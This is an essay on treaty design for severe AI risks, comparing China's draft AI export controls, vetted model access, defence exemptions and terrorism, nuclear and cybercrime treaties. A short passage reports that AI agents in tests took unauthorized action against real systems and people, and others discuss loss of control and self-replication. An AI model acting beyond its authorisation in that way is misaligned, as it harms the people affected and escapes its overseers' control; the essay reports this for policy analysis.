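China's draft export controls depend on how a technology leaves the country. On 16 October 2026 the government proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, explains that the draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and require a licence for AI technology that helps people find vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that attackers exploit. *China adds 40 technologies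 in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of AI agents that serve national defence and core government work.

The draft's controls would depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A Chinese supplier would need a licence to let a foreign bank install a restricted model on the bank's own servers. It would not need one to let the bank use the same model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets the bank's software send requests to the developer's servers. Open-source releases would qualify for an automatic licence. The controls would not cover technology that is already public through an open-source release or an academic paper.

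China's commerce ministry justifies the export controls in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) by saying that tools for generating malicious code could be used to attack critical infrastructure and would endanger everyone if non-state groups obtained them. It says the exemptions are meant to encourage open source and international cooperation.

They also suit Chinese companies. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, finds that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, the trained parameters that let anyone with suitable computers run a model. The distinction between access and transfer could allow firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba to keep expanding abroad while the government gains more oversight, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. *China won't stop its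 AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that, less than a week after the proposal, a social media account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. China also promised easier exports to fellow members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its 29 founding signatories include no major Western democracy, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

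Exempting online access from a treaty on dangerous capabilities would leave a large gap, because an attacker looking for weaknesses in a bank's software needs only the model's answers. But a developer can monitor requests and cut off a suspicious user, while nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. By that reasoning, exempting open release would be riskier.

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has made exceptions for particular users. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability, but gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review of the public evidence, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but said the practical gain in finding them was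 unclear. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's two newest top models are the same underlying model. Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, is generally available, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Vetting is meant to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers get the same tool. It favours organisations that can pass it and have staff who can act on what the model finds. A small software company without access has to hope that somebody else finds its flaws before attackers do. Governments outside the arrangement may also react. AsiaOne reports that the capabilities of models like Mythos worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions.

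This is a company's policy, and the drafters of a treaty would have to decide whether to recognise it. A definition based on capability alone would treat Fable and Mythos as the same model, since they differ only in safeguards and customers. To permit one and restrict the other, drafters would need an exemption for approved users, and states would have to agree on who approves them.

### One model, four holders

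Suppose a general-purpose model is exceptionally good at finding software vulnerabilities. Four organisations have it, all in an EU country that has also joined the Council of Europe's convention. A defence ministry uses it only to prepare attacks on enemy networks. A contractor does the same work for the ministry and also sells security checks to banks. A public hospital vetted by the developer uses it to search its own systems for flaws. The fourth organisation, a company, publishes the model's weights for anyone to download.

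| Holder | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry | Outside | Outside |
| Contractor, work for the ministry | Outside | Outside |
| Contractor, work for banks | Inside | Depends on how the state has chosen to deal with companies |
| Vetted hospital | Inside | Inside if the hospital is a public authority and its use could affect human rights |
| Open-weight publisher | Most open-source systems are outside, but a model that poses "systemic risk" keeps its duties | Probably outside before release; afterwards depends on how the state has chosen to deal with companies |

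A system within a law's scope may still face few requirements. The AI Act's strictest rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which might not include a tool that looks for flaws in a hospital's network. Still, the two European texts cover the hospital, which is trying to protect patients, but not the ministry, which is trying to break into systems.

China's draft would sort the holders differently. A Chinese developer whose technology met the listed criteria would need a licence to install a copy at the ministry, the contractor or the hospital, but not to give them online access. All three licence requirements would probably lapse once the publisher released the weights, since the technology would then be public. A Chinese defence ministry using the model within China would face no restriction, because the model would not have left the country.

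Under vetting like Anthropic's, the developer decides whom to accept. It could accept the hospital and refuse the contractor, whatever either government thought. It would have no reason to give the publisher the weights, because once they were published, anyone could use the model without being vetted.

The four copies are equally capable, so an exempt copy can endanger people outside the exemption. Something similar happened in 2017, when attackers used a leaked hacking tool, EternalBlue, to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals across England. The US National Security Agency had reportedly developed the tool. An AI agreement that left out defence ministries entirely would not require them to guard their copies.

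### Comparison with the terrorism negotiations

Much of the argument over the draft terrorism convention concerns people who take up arms for a cause that many governments support. AI talks have had no close equivalent so far. As far as public reporting shows, no government argues that a liberation movement should be free to design pathogens with AI. The terrorism dispute also concerns the state's own forces, and this issue does arise in AI talks, but the governments that have written AI rules seem largely to agree on exempting those forces. The EU's members wanted their militaries left out of the AI Act, and the Council of Europe's members and the eleven outside states adopted a convention that excludes defence completely.

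An exemption that every negotiating government wants for itself should meet less resistance than the broad exemption for soldiers that the OIC opposed. This should make an AI agreement easier to reach.

But many governments negotiating a global AI treaty would have nothing to exempt. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that companies in the United States and China build most of the most capable general-purpose models, while the risks affect every country. Their survey covers 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, each of which has to govern models from companies it cannot license or tax. Outside the EU, none of the 20 legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Such states could end up in a position like the OIC's if a treaty restricted their companies and universities but not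 American and Chinese military programmes. This comparison is an extrapolation that Schwab and colleagues do not make. These states might still accept the terms if the treaty gave them information or access they now lack.

Exemptions that favour particular industries could also cause disputes. An exemption for open release would especially help Chinese labs, while an exemption for vetted users would help companies that keep their weights private, such as Anthropic. Each side could defend its preference with a respectable argument about safety or openness, much as both sides of the terrorism dispute can appeal to international law. But these preferences may not last. AsiaOne mentions a July 2026 Reuters report that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models.

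An AI agreement that was easy to reach might achieve less than the terrorism convention would. Even if the draft convention exempted soldiers, it would still cover the bombers and hijackers it was mainly written for. But the AI systems most likely to cause mass harm may belong to governments or their contractors, and a treaty with a broad defence exclusion would miss them. Lamberth and Scharre explain in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* why governments would still insist on the exclusion. States resist limits on militarily valuable weapons, however terrible. They have widely denounced chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which are far more destructive and also far more useful to them.

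Lamberth and Scharre also find that states at war have generally complied better with complete bans than with rules that permit some uses. Before the First World War, states had banned poison gas only when it was released by projectiles, so Germany's first large-scale gas attack, at Ypres, was technically allowed because it released chlorine from canisters. A defence exclusion could create a similar loophole, letting a government take a civilian lab's most dangerous model outside the treaty by giving the lab a military contract. The AI Act's requirement that the purpose be exclusively military would make this harder, but someone would have to verify the purpose.

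Exemptions would also be hard to verify. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that monitoring can reassure a rival that a state is complying but can also reveal weaknesses the rival could exploit. The same chips can train a chatbot or a military model, so inspectors couldn't confirm that a data centre was doing only exempt work without learning something about that work. The exemption would also give the centre's owner a legal reason to turn them away.

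### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain cost

Exemptions need not prevent a treaty. The strongest evidence is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which divides its parties into two unequal classes. The states that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep nuclear weapons. Every other party promises never to acquire them and accepts inspections. In return, the treaty recognises those parties' right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

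The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bans states without nuclear weapons from having nuclear explosives, but not from using nuclear energy for other military purposes, such as powering a submarine. Under the standard inspection agreement, these states can withdraw nuclear material from normal inspections while they use it in a naval reactor. Drafters included this exemption in the early 1970s because some governments wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered ships. The exemption now matters for Australia and Brazil, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines.

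The bargain has achieved a lot. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Nearly every country has joined, including many that thought the terms were unfair.

It also had lasting drawbacks. India refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory, and later built nuclear weapons. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out, and both are nuclear-armed. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. The five permitted states still have their arsenals more than half a century after promising to negotiate disarmament. Frustration with them helped lead 122 states to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

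An AI treaty probably could not copy the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain directly. A test explosion was a public event with a date, so it was clear which states had tested a weapon by 1967. States would have no such event for AI, and the capabilities that seem exceptional when they sign may be common a few years later. Nuclear weapons also require enriched uranium or plutonium, which is difficult to produce, while a thief can copy a model's weights. Lamberth and Scharre think it unlikely that states could "bottle up" a technology as widespread as AI. Limits on the most advanced chips might work more like limits on nuclear material, since few companies can make them.

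Unlike the European texts, the NPT places obligations on the states it exempts. Five states may keep their nuclear weapons, but they must not transfer them or help others acquire them. An AI agreement could similarly allow military models but require every state to protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. Defence ministries would have more reason to resist this exemption because it would be narrower than the one in the Council of Europe's convention, but it would give states without such models something in exchange for accepting limits of their own.

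## Treaties on specific acts instead of a general definition

Governments have acted against terrorism without a general definition by agreeing on treaties about specific acts. Diplomats who disagreed about liberation movements could still agree that hijacking airliners should be prohibited. The United Nations' *International legal instruments* lists 19 instruments concluded since 1963 on particular kinds of attack. Seven deal with civil aviation and four with ships and offshore platforms. The rest cover subjects such as hostage-taking, bombings, terrorist financing and nuclear material. Saul points out that most of the instruments never mention terrorism.

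Countries could do the same for AI, for example by signing one treaty on biological weapons and another on cyber attacks, without defining "catastrophic AI".

### How the hijacking treaty works

Most sectoral treaties name a physical act and require states to make it a crime and to prosecute or extradite suspects. The *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft* (The Hague, 1970) is a typical example.

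The 1970 Hague Convention on aircraft hijacking defines a narrow offence. Anyone on board an aircraft in flight who unlawfully seizes or takes control of it by force, threats or other intimidation commits the offence, as does anyone who attempts this or helps. An aircraft is in flight from the moment its outer doors close after boarding until one of them opens to let people off. The hijacker's motive makes no difference, so a militant demanding the release of prisoners, an extortionist and a dissident escaping a dictatorship all commit the same crime.

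Each party must punish hijacking with "severe penalties". Its courts must be able to try anyone who hijacks an aircraft on its register, and any hijacker still on board when the plane lands on its territory. A state that finds a suspect within its borders must extradite them or submit the case to its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever" and wherever the hijacking took place. The prosecutors decide as they would for any other serious crime, so they can still drop a weak case.

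Like the League's 1937 convention, the hijacking convention leaves the political offence exception in place. But a state that refuses extradition must put the case to its own prosecutors. If a similar treaty had covered assassinations in 1934, the court in Turin could still have refused to hand over Pavelić and Kvaternik, but Italy would have had to consider prosecuting them itself. A 1973 treaty now applies this rule to attacks on visiting heads of state.

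The hijacking convention also has an exemption, for aircraft in military, customs or police service. The exemption depends on the aircraft, not on who seizes it, so negotiators never had to decide whether a hijacker could be a freedom fighter. They worked quickly. According to the Commonwealth of Nations, the UN's aviation agency asked for a study in September 1968, a conference adopted the treaty in December 1970, and it entered into force ten months later. By 1982 it had 100 parties.

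Aviation diplomats had an easier subject than the people drafting a general convention, so other work by the convention's own negotiators is a better comparison. The General Assembly created a committee on terrorism treaties in 1996. UNODC notes that the committee produced the 1997 treaty on terrorist bombings and is still discussing the draft convention. By 2010, the bombings treaty's exclusion clause had become "now-standard", according to *Two New Law Enforcement Cooperation Treaties* (2011), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The OIC opposes that clause in the draft convention. States that would not accept the wording in a general treaty accepted it in treaties on bombs and aircraft, probably because a bad exclusion clause in a narrow treaty affects only one method of fighting.

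Narrow subjects also made it easier to draft around disagreements. The 1979 treaty on hostages calls hostage-taking a manifestation of international terrorism, but only in its preamble. A UN Human Rights Council document suggests that the articles omit the word because states could not agree on its meaning. The treaty also mentions peoples fighting for self-determination, a major point of dispute in the draft convention. This creates no gap in accountability, as Casey-Maslen explains in the Lieber Institute's *The Prosecution of Terrorism as a War Crime* (2025), because the treaty ceases to apply in such conflicts only where humanitarian law already obliges states to prosecute hostage-takers or hand them over.

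### The annex in the Financing Convention

In 1999 states adopted a treaty against paying for terrorism, the Financing Convention. Its drafters could not avoid saying what terrorism was, because sending money to someone is not a crime in itself. Article 2, as reproduced in Likumi.lv's *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism*, does this in two parts. It makes it an offence to provide or collect funds with the intention or knowledge that someone will use them for either of the following:

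- an offence under one of the treaties in the convention's annex, which lists nine earlier sectoral treaties;
- any other act intended to kill or seriously injure a civilian, or anyone else taking no active part in a war, when its purpose is to intimidate a population or to compel a government or international organisation to act.

If a man sends money to a group that plans to hijack a plane, prosecutors can use the annex and need not prove that the hijacking had a political purpose. If the group instead plans to shoot shoppers until the government frees its leader, no annexed treaty covers the plan, so prosecutors would use the general definition. The attack does not have to happen in either case, because the convention does not require that anyone spend the money on it.

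The second part comes close to defining terrorism, and it applies in wartime. The drafters dealt with armed conflict by specifying who the victims must be instead of exempting certain attackers. It covers paying for an attack on civilians, whichever side carries it out, but not paying for an attack on soldiers in battle. Jordan unsuccessfully proposed a similar solution for the draft convention in 2005.

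A state can also exclude any treaty in the annex that it has not joined, as the Bahamas did in 2005 for items 5 to 9, according to the Dutch government's Overheid.nl Treaty Database. This option probably helped the convention attract parties. By June 2025 it had 190, which Casey-Maslen says is by far the most of any sectoral terrorism treaty. In its 2004 resolution 1566, the Security Council reused the idea of referring to the sectoral treaties.

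States accepted a definition in the financing treaty that they would not accept in a general one, perhaps mostly because it was for what Saul calls a "limited purpose". A court can use it to convict someone of financing without any government having to agree that an armed group it supports is terrorist for every other legal purpose. The disagreement has continued, though. Iran has since joined with reservations, and in 2026 the United States objected that three of them were incompatible with suppressing terrorist financing "irrespective of where they take place and who carries them out", according to the Overheid.nl Treaty Database.

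Judges can also read a treaty narrowly because its purpose is limited. According to the encyclopedia entry *Terrorist Financing Convention*, the International Court of Justice held in 2024, in a case Ukraine brought against Russia, that the convention covers funds but not the supply of weapons. Under that ruling, giving an armed group free access to a powerful AI model would probably not count as financing either.

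### What the sectoral treaties achieved and what they missed

Saul concludes that the approach has made it possible to suppress much terrorism and has produced working cooperation between states, while avoiding a definition they could not agree on. It is harder to show how many attacks the treaties prevented. Hijackings became less common in the 1970s, but American airports began screening all passengers in 1973, and the United States and Cuba made their own agreement on hijackers that year. The hijacking convention may have contributed less to the decline than passenger screening did, but it clearly reduced the number of countries where a hijacker could land and expect to go free.

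A weakness of these treaties is that states tend to write them after an attack, about the method used in it. In November 2008 ten gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai, at places including a railway station, two hotels and a café. They took hostages and set off explosives, and sectoral treaties cover both. But Saul notes that no treaty covers attacks with small arms. The shootings were murder under Indian law, but India lacked a treaty obliging any country where a suspect was found to prosecute or extradite them for the shootings. Parties to the Financing Convention must make it a crime to fund a massacre by gunmen, yet no sectoral treaty requires them to act against the gunmen. The draft convention would close this gap, because its offence covers attacks "by any means".

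New technology can also open gaps in these treaties. The 1970 convention applied only to a hijacker on board the aircraft, so it did not cover someone who took control of a plane from the ground. The Centre for International Law's *2010 Beijing Protocol* (2010) gives the amended wording, which drops the words "on board" and adds seizure "by any technological means". That wording would also cover a hijacker who used an AI system to break into a plane's controls. Delegates approved the protocol by 57 votes to 13, according to ICAO's *Beijing Final Act* (2010). AI developers now release new models every few months, but the protocol took effect only in 2018, 48 years after the convention it amended.

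### Treaties that already cover AI-assisted attacks

The sectoral treaties apply whether or not an attacker uses AI, because they define crimes mostly by the act rather than the tool. If someone designed a pathogen with a model's help and released it in a railway station, the 1997 bombings treaty would cover the attack, since its definition of a lethal device includes one that spreads biological agents. A 2010 aviation convention makes it a crime to release such agents from a civil aircraft or to mount a cyber attack on air navigation facilities. These treaties don't cover the stage before an attack, when the model is available but nobody has used it yet.

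The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or keeping biological agents or toxins except in types and quantities justified by peaceful purposes (a general-purpose criterion). The ban applies however the agent was made, so it already covers agents designed with AI. Each state must also prevent such activities on its own territory.

But instructions for making a biological agent are not themselves an agent, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no rule on whether a company may sell a model that can write them. The convention forbids helping states and international organisations to acquire biological weapons, but it does not mention individuals, and it has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is stronger because it forbids helping "anyone" to do what it prohibits and has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical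 Weapons. In March 2026 that organisation began listing ways people might misuse AI to make chemical weapons, according to the FAQ of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*.

Some experts would rather apply these treaties to AI than write new ones. In December 2025, 76 experts discussed red lines in London at the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and law. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a report by the non-profit organiser, The Future Society, says that several participants wanted to ground limits on AI in the biological, chemical and nuclear treaties, partly through court rulings. They argued that a new treaty might be weaker than the existing ones. A major advantage of this approach is that nearly every state has already joined those treaties, but its weak point is the reliance on courts. A state that suspects a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention can complain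 to the Security Council, where five countries have a veto, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction. The General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion, but it would not be binding.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, requires states to criminalise breaking into computer systems, intercepting private data, and damaging data or systems. The offence is the same whether a hacker types the commands or uses an AI agent. The convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force.

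The convention also covers hacking tools, but only programs "designed or adapted primarily" for these crimes, and only if the supplier intends them to be used for crime. Someone who trained a model to write ransomware and sold it to gangs would meet both conditions, but a company selling a general-purpose model that is excellent at finding software flaws would meet neither. The convention also protects people who test systems with permission, such as the vetted hospital in the earlier example. These limits make sense for ordinary software, since security researchers and criminals use many of the same programs, but they mean that the convention barely applies to the developer of a frontier model.

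Terrorism was also a problem in the cybercrime negotiations. Russia's 2021 draft included offences related to terrorism and extremism. The final text includes neither, and the General Assembly left any further offences to a possible protocol. This recent example suggests that states can still reach agreement by leaving out the category they dispute.

No treaty covers whether an AI system may decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty governs who may have nuclear weapons, not how their owners decide to use them, and the 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism covers acts by individuals. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision. This is the closest thing to a rule, but it is a political statement by two of the nine nuclear-armed states, and it concerns only the final decision. Participants at the Athens Roundtable worried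 that even if a human makes that decision, fast AI analysis could leave leaders too little time to think, or an officer might simply approve whatever the system recommends.

This line would be the easiest of the three to put into words. But the hijacking model doesn't suit it, because it would restrain governments, and no state is going to extradite its own nuclear commanders. It would have to be an arms control agreement, and verifying compliance would require some access to governments' most secret systems.

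### How far the lists of dangers agree

A domain-by-domain approach needs agreement on the domains, and there is already quite a lot of agreement. The Call's organisers held six workshops in five countries in six months and report that the same six domains came up independently in each workshop. Participants at the Athens Roundtable named seven domains. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Extreme risks from AI*, which announces a webinar for members of parliament, lists four areas, which it attributes to independent expert assessments.

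| Domain | Global Call workshops | Athens Roundtable | Inter-Parliamentary Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Biological and chemical only |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes, including risks to nuclear command |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | Yes | Yes, with children's safety | Yes |
| Children's safety | Yes | Part of manipulation | No |
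| Lethal autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes, with military escalation | No |
| AI control of critical infrastructure | Part of offensive cyber | Yes | No |
| Human rights and justice | No | Yes | No |

All three include the weapons, cyber attack, manipulation and loss of control. But the three surveys are not independent, because the Athens Roundtable was one of the six workshops, The Future Society helps to run the Call, and the parliamentary union's notice promotes it. People who attend a workshop on red lines have also usually already decided that some are necessary.

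Schwab and colleagues applied a tougher test, national practice. They searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of their 20 jurisdictions for prohibitions aimed at general-purpose AI and found 127. Of these, 90 forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. In the EU, Brazil, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, all but one of the prohibitions deal with manipulation, children's safety or human rights.

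Jurisdictions that address loss of control use very different language. Ethics guidelines in the United Arab Emirates say that AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a real-time kill switch, while India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions. The EU's code of practice tells developers not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. No two of these provisions have the same trigger. None of the 127 prohibitions sets a capability threshold, and 56 percent don't specify who would notice a breach.

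Schwab and colleagues conclude that negotiators would find little national practice to build on where the potential harm is greatest. That is probably right for rules about models, but their count understates how much law covers conduct. They included technology-neutral laws only if the text expressly covered AI-generated material or AI-assisted conduct. Their count therefore leaves out ordinary laws against making nerve gas or hacking a power station, although these would apply to someone who did either with a model's help. They also left out defence and national security, where governments may have unpublished rules.

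The paper offers a plausible reason for the pattern, which is that prohibitions are most common where a country already had suitable law, such as a criminal code or online safety rules. The treaties on specific terrorist acts had the same advantage, since nearly every state already punished murder and kidnapping before it promised to prosecute hijackers.

### The dispute over naming no lines

The Global Call asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" red lines by the end of 2026 but did not propose any. Its FAQ gives examples, such as a ban on deploying AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction, but says the campaign doesn't endorse any specific red lines. With less than a month left, governments have reached no such agreement, as far as public reporting shows. However, red lines are among the priorities for the UN's new dialogue on AI governance, according to the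 United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*.

Some potential allies were annoyed that the Call drew no specific lines. One critic complained that it amounted to asking for AI to be governed well. The critic saw its examples as ordinary targets for regulation, with no clear point at which anyone would have to act, and thought current models had arguably already crossed the one on weapons. The critic also expected signatories who had imagined very different rules to discover later that they disagreed.

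One of the organisers replied that the breadth was deliberate. Even the core team had doubts about the wording of particular lines and thought that some versions would do more harm than good, so including specific wording in the statement would probably have ended the project. The organiser thought the exact wording should be negotiated and didn't think it mattered much if a threshold was somewhat arbitrary. Aviation and nuclear regulators also pick a tolerable probability of disaster, and nobody can prove that a figure ten times higher or lower would have been wrong. The organiser suggested that a technical body could set the details and revise them, but conceded that the critic might be right about later conflict.

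Both have a point, but the terrorism record supports the critic more. In the 1970s, states agreed in principle to condemn terrorism, but this brought them no closer to a definition. The sectoral treaties began instead with acts specific enough that a government could see what it was giving up. However, the Call was a public statement, not a treaty. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including several former heads of state, and their support may have been more useful at that stage than a good definition with few supporters.

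The examples have also become more specific. The cyber attack example now covers AI that can carry out every stage of an attack on well-defended infrastructure by itself, and AI that finds and exploits unknown flaws faster than defenders can repair them. A tester could start from these descriptions, though it is unclear whether tests can reliably identify such a model.

### Risks with no criminal act to name

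A frontier model can be used in many domains. This matters much more for treaties that restrict models than for treaties about crimes, since prosecutors can charge a poisoner under one treaty and a hacker under another even if both used the same model. If a biological agreement required a company to withdraw a model that a cyber agreement allowed, the company would in practice have to withdraw it for everyone, including people who used it only for office work. A danger that no treaty listed would also go unregulated, the same gap that the Mumbai attacks exposed in the terrorism treaties.

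The Financing Convention suggests a partial remedy. An AI treaty could list the biological, chemical, bombing, nuclear terrorism and cybercrime treaties in an annex, and make it an offence to supply a model or computing power to someone knowing that they intend to do something those treaties prohibit. A general clause could add any other act intended to kill large numbers of people. Nobody would have to define a dangerous capability. This is an extrapolation from the terrorism treaties. Its obvious limit is that a company that publishes a model for everyone usually doesn't know who will misuse it.

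Loss of control is a harder problem because it may involve no offender. Schwab and colleagues mention that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers described AI agents that had taken unauthorized action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten test runs. The cybercrime convention applies to people who intentionally break into a computer. If an agent breaks in without anyone's instructions, it isn't clear whose intention a court would examine.

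Drafters could instead name specific acts by developers. Participants at the Athens Roundtable discussed banning systems that update their own weights in real time, and denying advanced models access to the hardware they run on. Some acts are fairly easy to describe. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that autonomous self-replication involves identifiable actions, whereas "power-seeking" could describe an AI that asks for more computing power to finish a harmless job. The post suggests first agreeing on which behaviour is clearly acceptable and which clearly isn't, then using case studies to narrow the gap between them.

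Automated AI research is difficult for a different reason: using AI to improve AI is normal work at the leading companies. When states banned hijacking, practically everyone already considered it a crime, and no government or large industry depended on it. The Athens participants noted that automated AI research had already begun and that any limit would look arbitrary because the process is gradual. They also expected governments and companies to claim that light human oversight was enough, on the grounds that their country had to win the AI race. An agreement would therefore face the disputes over exemptions that sectoral treaties mostly kept under control.

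*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty aimed at AI far more capable than humans, restricts infrastructure instead of naming a prohibited act. Only parties to the treaty could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. One of its precedents is the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which shows that states can ban a specific weapon before it is widely used. But that protocol bans only lasers specifically designed to blind people, so armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances. A similar ban on AI designed to make weapons would not cover general-purpose models.

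Separate treaties for each domain could probably cover most deliberate misuse by individuals and groups, leaving attackers few countries willing to shelter them. That would be valuable if the main danger is terrorists using chatbots, but much less so if it is an AI system that nobody controls or a government's own programme. Experts disagree about how the risk divides among these. Prosecuting those responsible for a pandemic would also do little to make up for failing to prevent it.

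A sectoral treaty can also impose duties before any crime is committed. A 1991 convention requires manufacturers to add a chemical marker to plastic explosives so that detectors can find them. States had three years to use up, mark or destroy most of their old unmarked stocks, and fifteen years for those held by the military and police, which got no permanent exemption. An AI version could require safeguards or secure storage for certain models before release, regardless of how they were later used. But plastic explosive is easy to recognise, and the drafters of an AI treaty would still have to specify which models it covered.

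## Duties imposed without a shared definition

Governments can also agree on a duty and let each country decide what it covers. This is faster because they don't have to agree on a definition first. The UN Security Council did this with terrorism 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. AI companies did something similar at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and several governments have since written their own descriptions of severe AI risk.

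### Resolution 1373

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373 (2001)* binds every member state under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it did not need signatures or ratification. Each state must make terrorist acts "serious criminal offences" in its own law, with punishments that reflect their seriousness. States must also freeze terrorists' money, deny them refuge and help with one another's investigations. They had 90 days to report their progress to a new committee.

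The resolution uses the phrase "terrorist acts" throughout but never defines it. It also calls on states not to accept a political motive as a reason to refuse to extradite alleged terrorists. That would remove the exception that protected the Marseille suspects in 1934, even though each state defines the crime for itself.

The Council deliberately left terrorism undefined. Saul calls the omission "tactically brilliant" in the Global Observatory's *The Legal Black Hole in United Nations Counterterrorism*. The Council's 15 members would probably not have agreed on a definition, and if they had, many states outside the Council would have ignored it. Britain's ambassador at the time, Jeremy Greenstock, said that "what looks, smells and kills like terrorism is terrorism". Most governments were content to decide for themselves what counted as terrorism.

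The resolution succeeded in producing many new laws. Most countries had previously prosecuted terrorists for ordinary crimes such as murder, or for offences against public order or state security. Most began to enact terrorism offences only after 2001, according to Saul, who describes the resulting definitions as "startlingly diverse".

### Two national definitions

Britain's definition, in the Terrorism Act 2000, predates the resolution and has three parts. The first is an act, or the threat of one, that involves serious violence or serious damage to property, endangers life, creates a serious risk to public health or safety, or seriously interferes with an electronic system. The second is an aim of influencing a government or international organisation, or of intimidating the public. Prosecutors don't need to prove this part if the attacker used firearms or explosives. The third is the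 purpose of advancing a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

Saudi Arabia's 2017 terrorism law covers acts intended to disturb public order, destabilise the state or endanger national unity, whether or not they are violent. A separate article sets a prison term of five to ten years for portraying the king or crown prince in a way that brings religion or justice into disrepute.

Suppose a Saudi exile in London publishes an essay calling for an elected parliament. A Saudi prosecutor could treat the essay as terrorism, but publishing it is not a crime in Britain. An extradition request would therefore fail for lack of dual criminality, a result most people would welcome.

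Other mismatches are less welcome because they could let a suspect avoid trial. The British definition covers rebels who attack soldiers in a foreign war, even if they obey humanitarian law. The UK Supreme Court held in *R v Gul* in 2013 that international law does not forbid this. Some EU states exclude such fighting from their terrorism offences. If Britain asked one of them to extradite a man who had raised recruits for a rebel group, that state might find that he had committed no crime under its law and be unable to try him itself. The hijacking treaty closes this gap, but resolution 1373 could not because it had no common offence.

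Saul says only that differing definitions "may preclude" cooperation, and gives no count of requests that failed. Differing definitions probably hinder cooperation most on offences that exist only in terrorism law, such as supporting a group or preparing for an unspecified attack, and least on bombings and killings, since murder is a crime everywhere. The resolution also requires states to punish planning, preparation and support, so a vague definition of terrorism makes these offences vague too.

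Governments have used that vagueness against their opponents. In *Defining terrorism*, an Inter-Parliamentary Union guide for members of parliament, Castillo (2026) lists vague or overly broad definitions among the most common sources of human rights violations in counter-terrorism. In *Human Rights Council*, a statement for a human rights centre in Amman, Tlhacoane (2026) complains that Arab governments use terrorism laws to jail dissidents. During a UN debate in March 2026, a non-governmental organisation said Tunisia had used its law to arrest and prosecute political opponents, according to Fuhrer (2026) in *HRC61ST*, a Geneva advocacy group's account of the session.

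It is less clear how much of this the resolution caused. Authoritarian governments jailed critics long before 2001 and had other laws for the purpose. But the resolution gave them an international duty to cite, and the Council did little to stop them from citing it. Some organisations at the March debate doubted that a better definition would be enough, because they believed counter-terrorism powers are designed to avoid ordinary legal safeguards.

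### The narrow definition of 2004

The Council tried to limit the damage in resolution 1566 (2004), after criticism from human rights bodies. Under its description, an act is terrorism only if it meets all of these conditions:

- the person intends to cause death or serious injury, or takes hostages;
- the purpose is to create a state of terror, intimidate a population, or compel a government or international organisation to do something or refrain from it;
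- the act is already an offence under one of the sectoral treaties.

The Saudi exile's essay meets none of the conditions, while bombing a crowded station to force a government to withdraw its troops meets all of them. The link to the sectoral treaties also lets courts work from offences that states negotiated carefully and widely accept.

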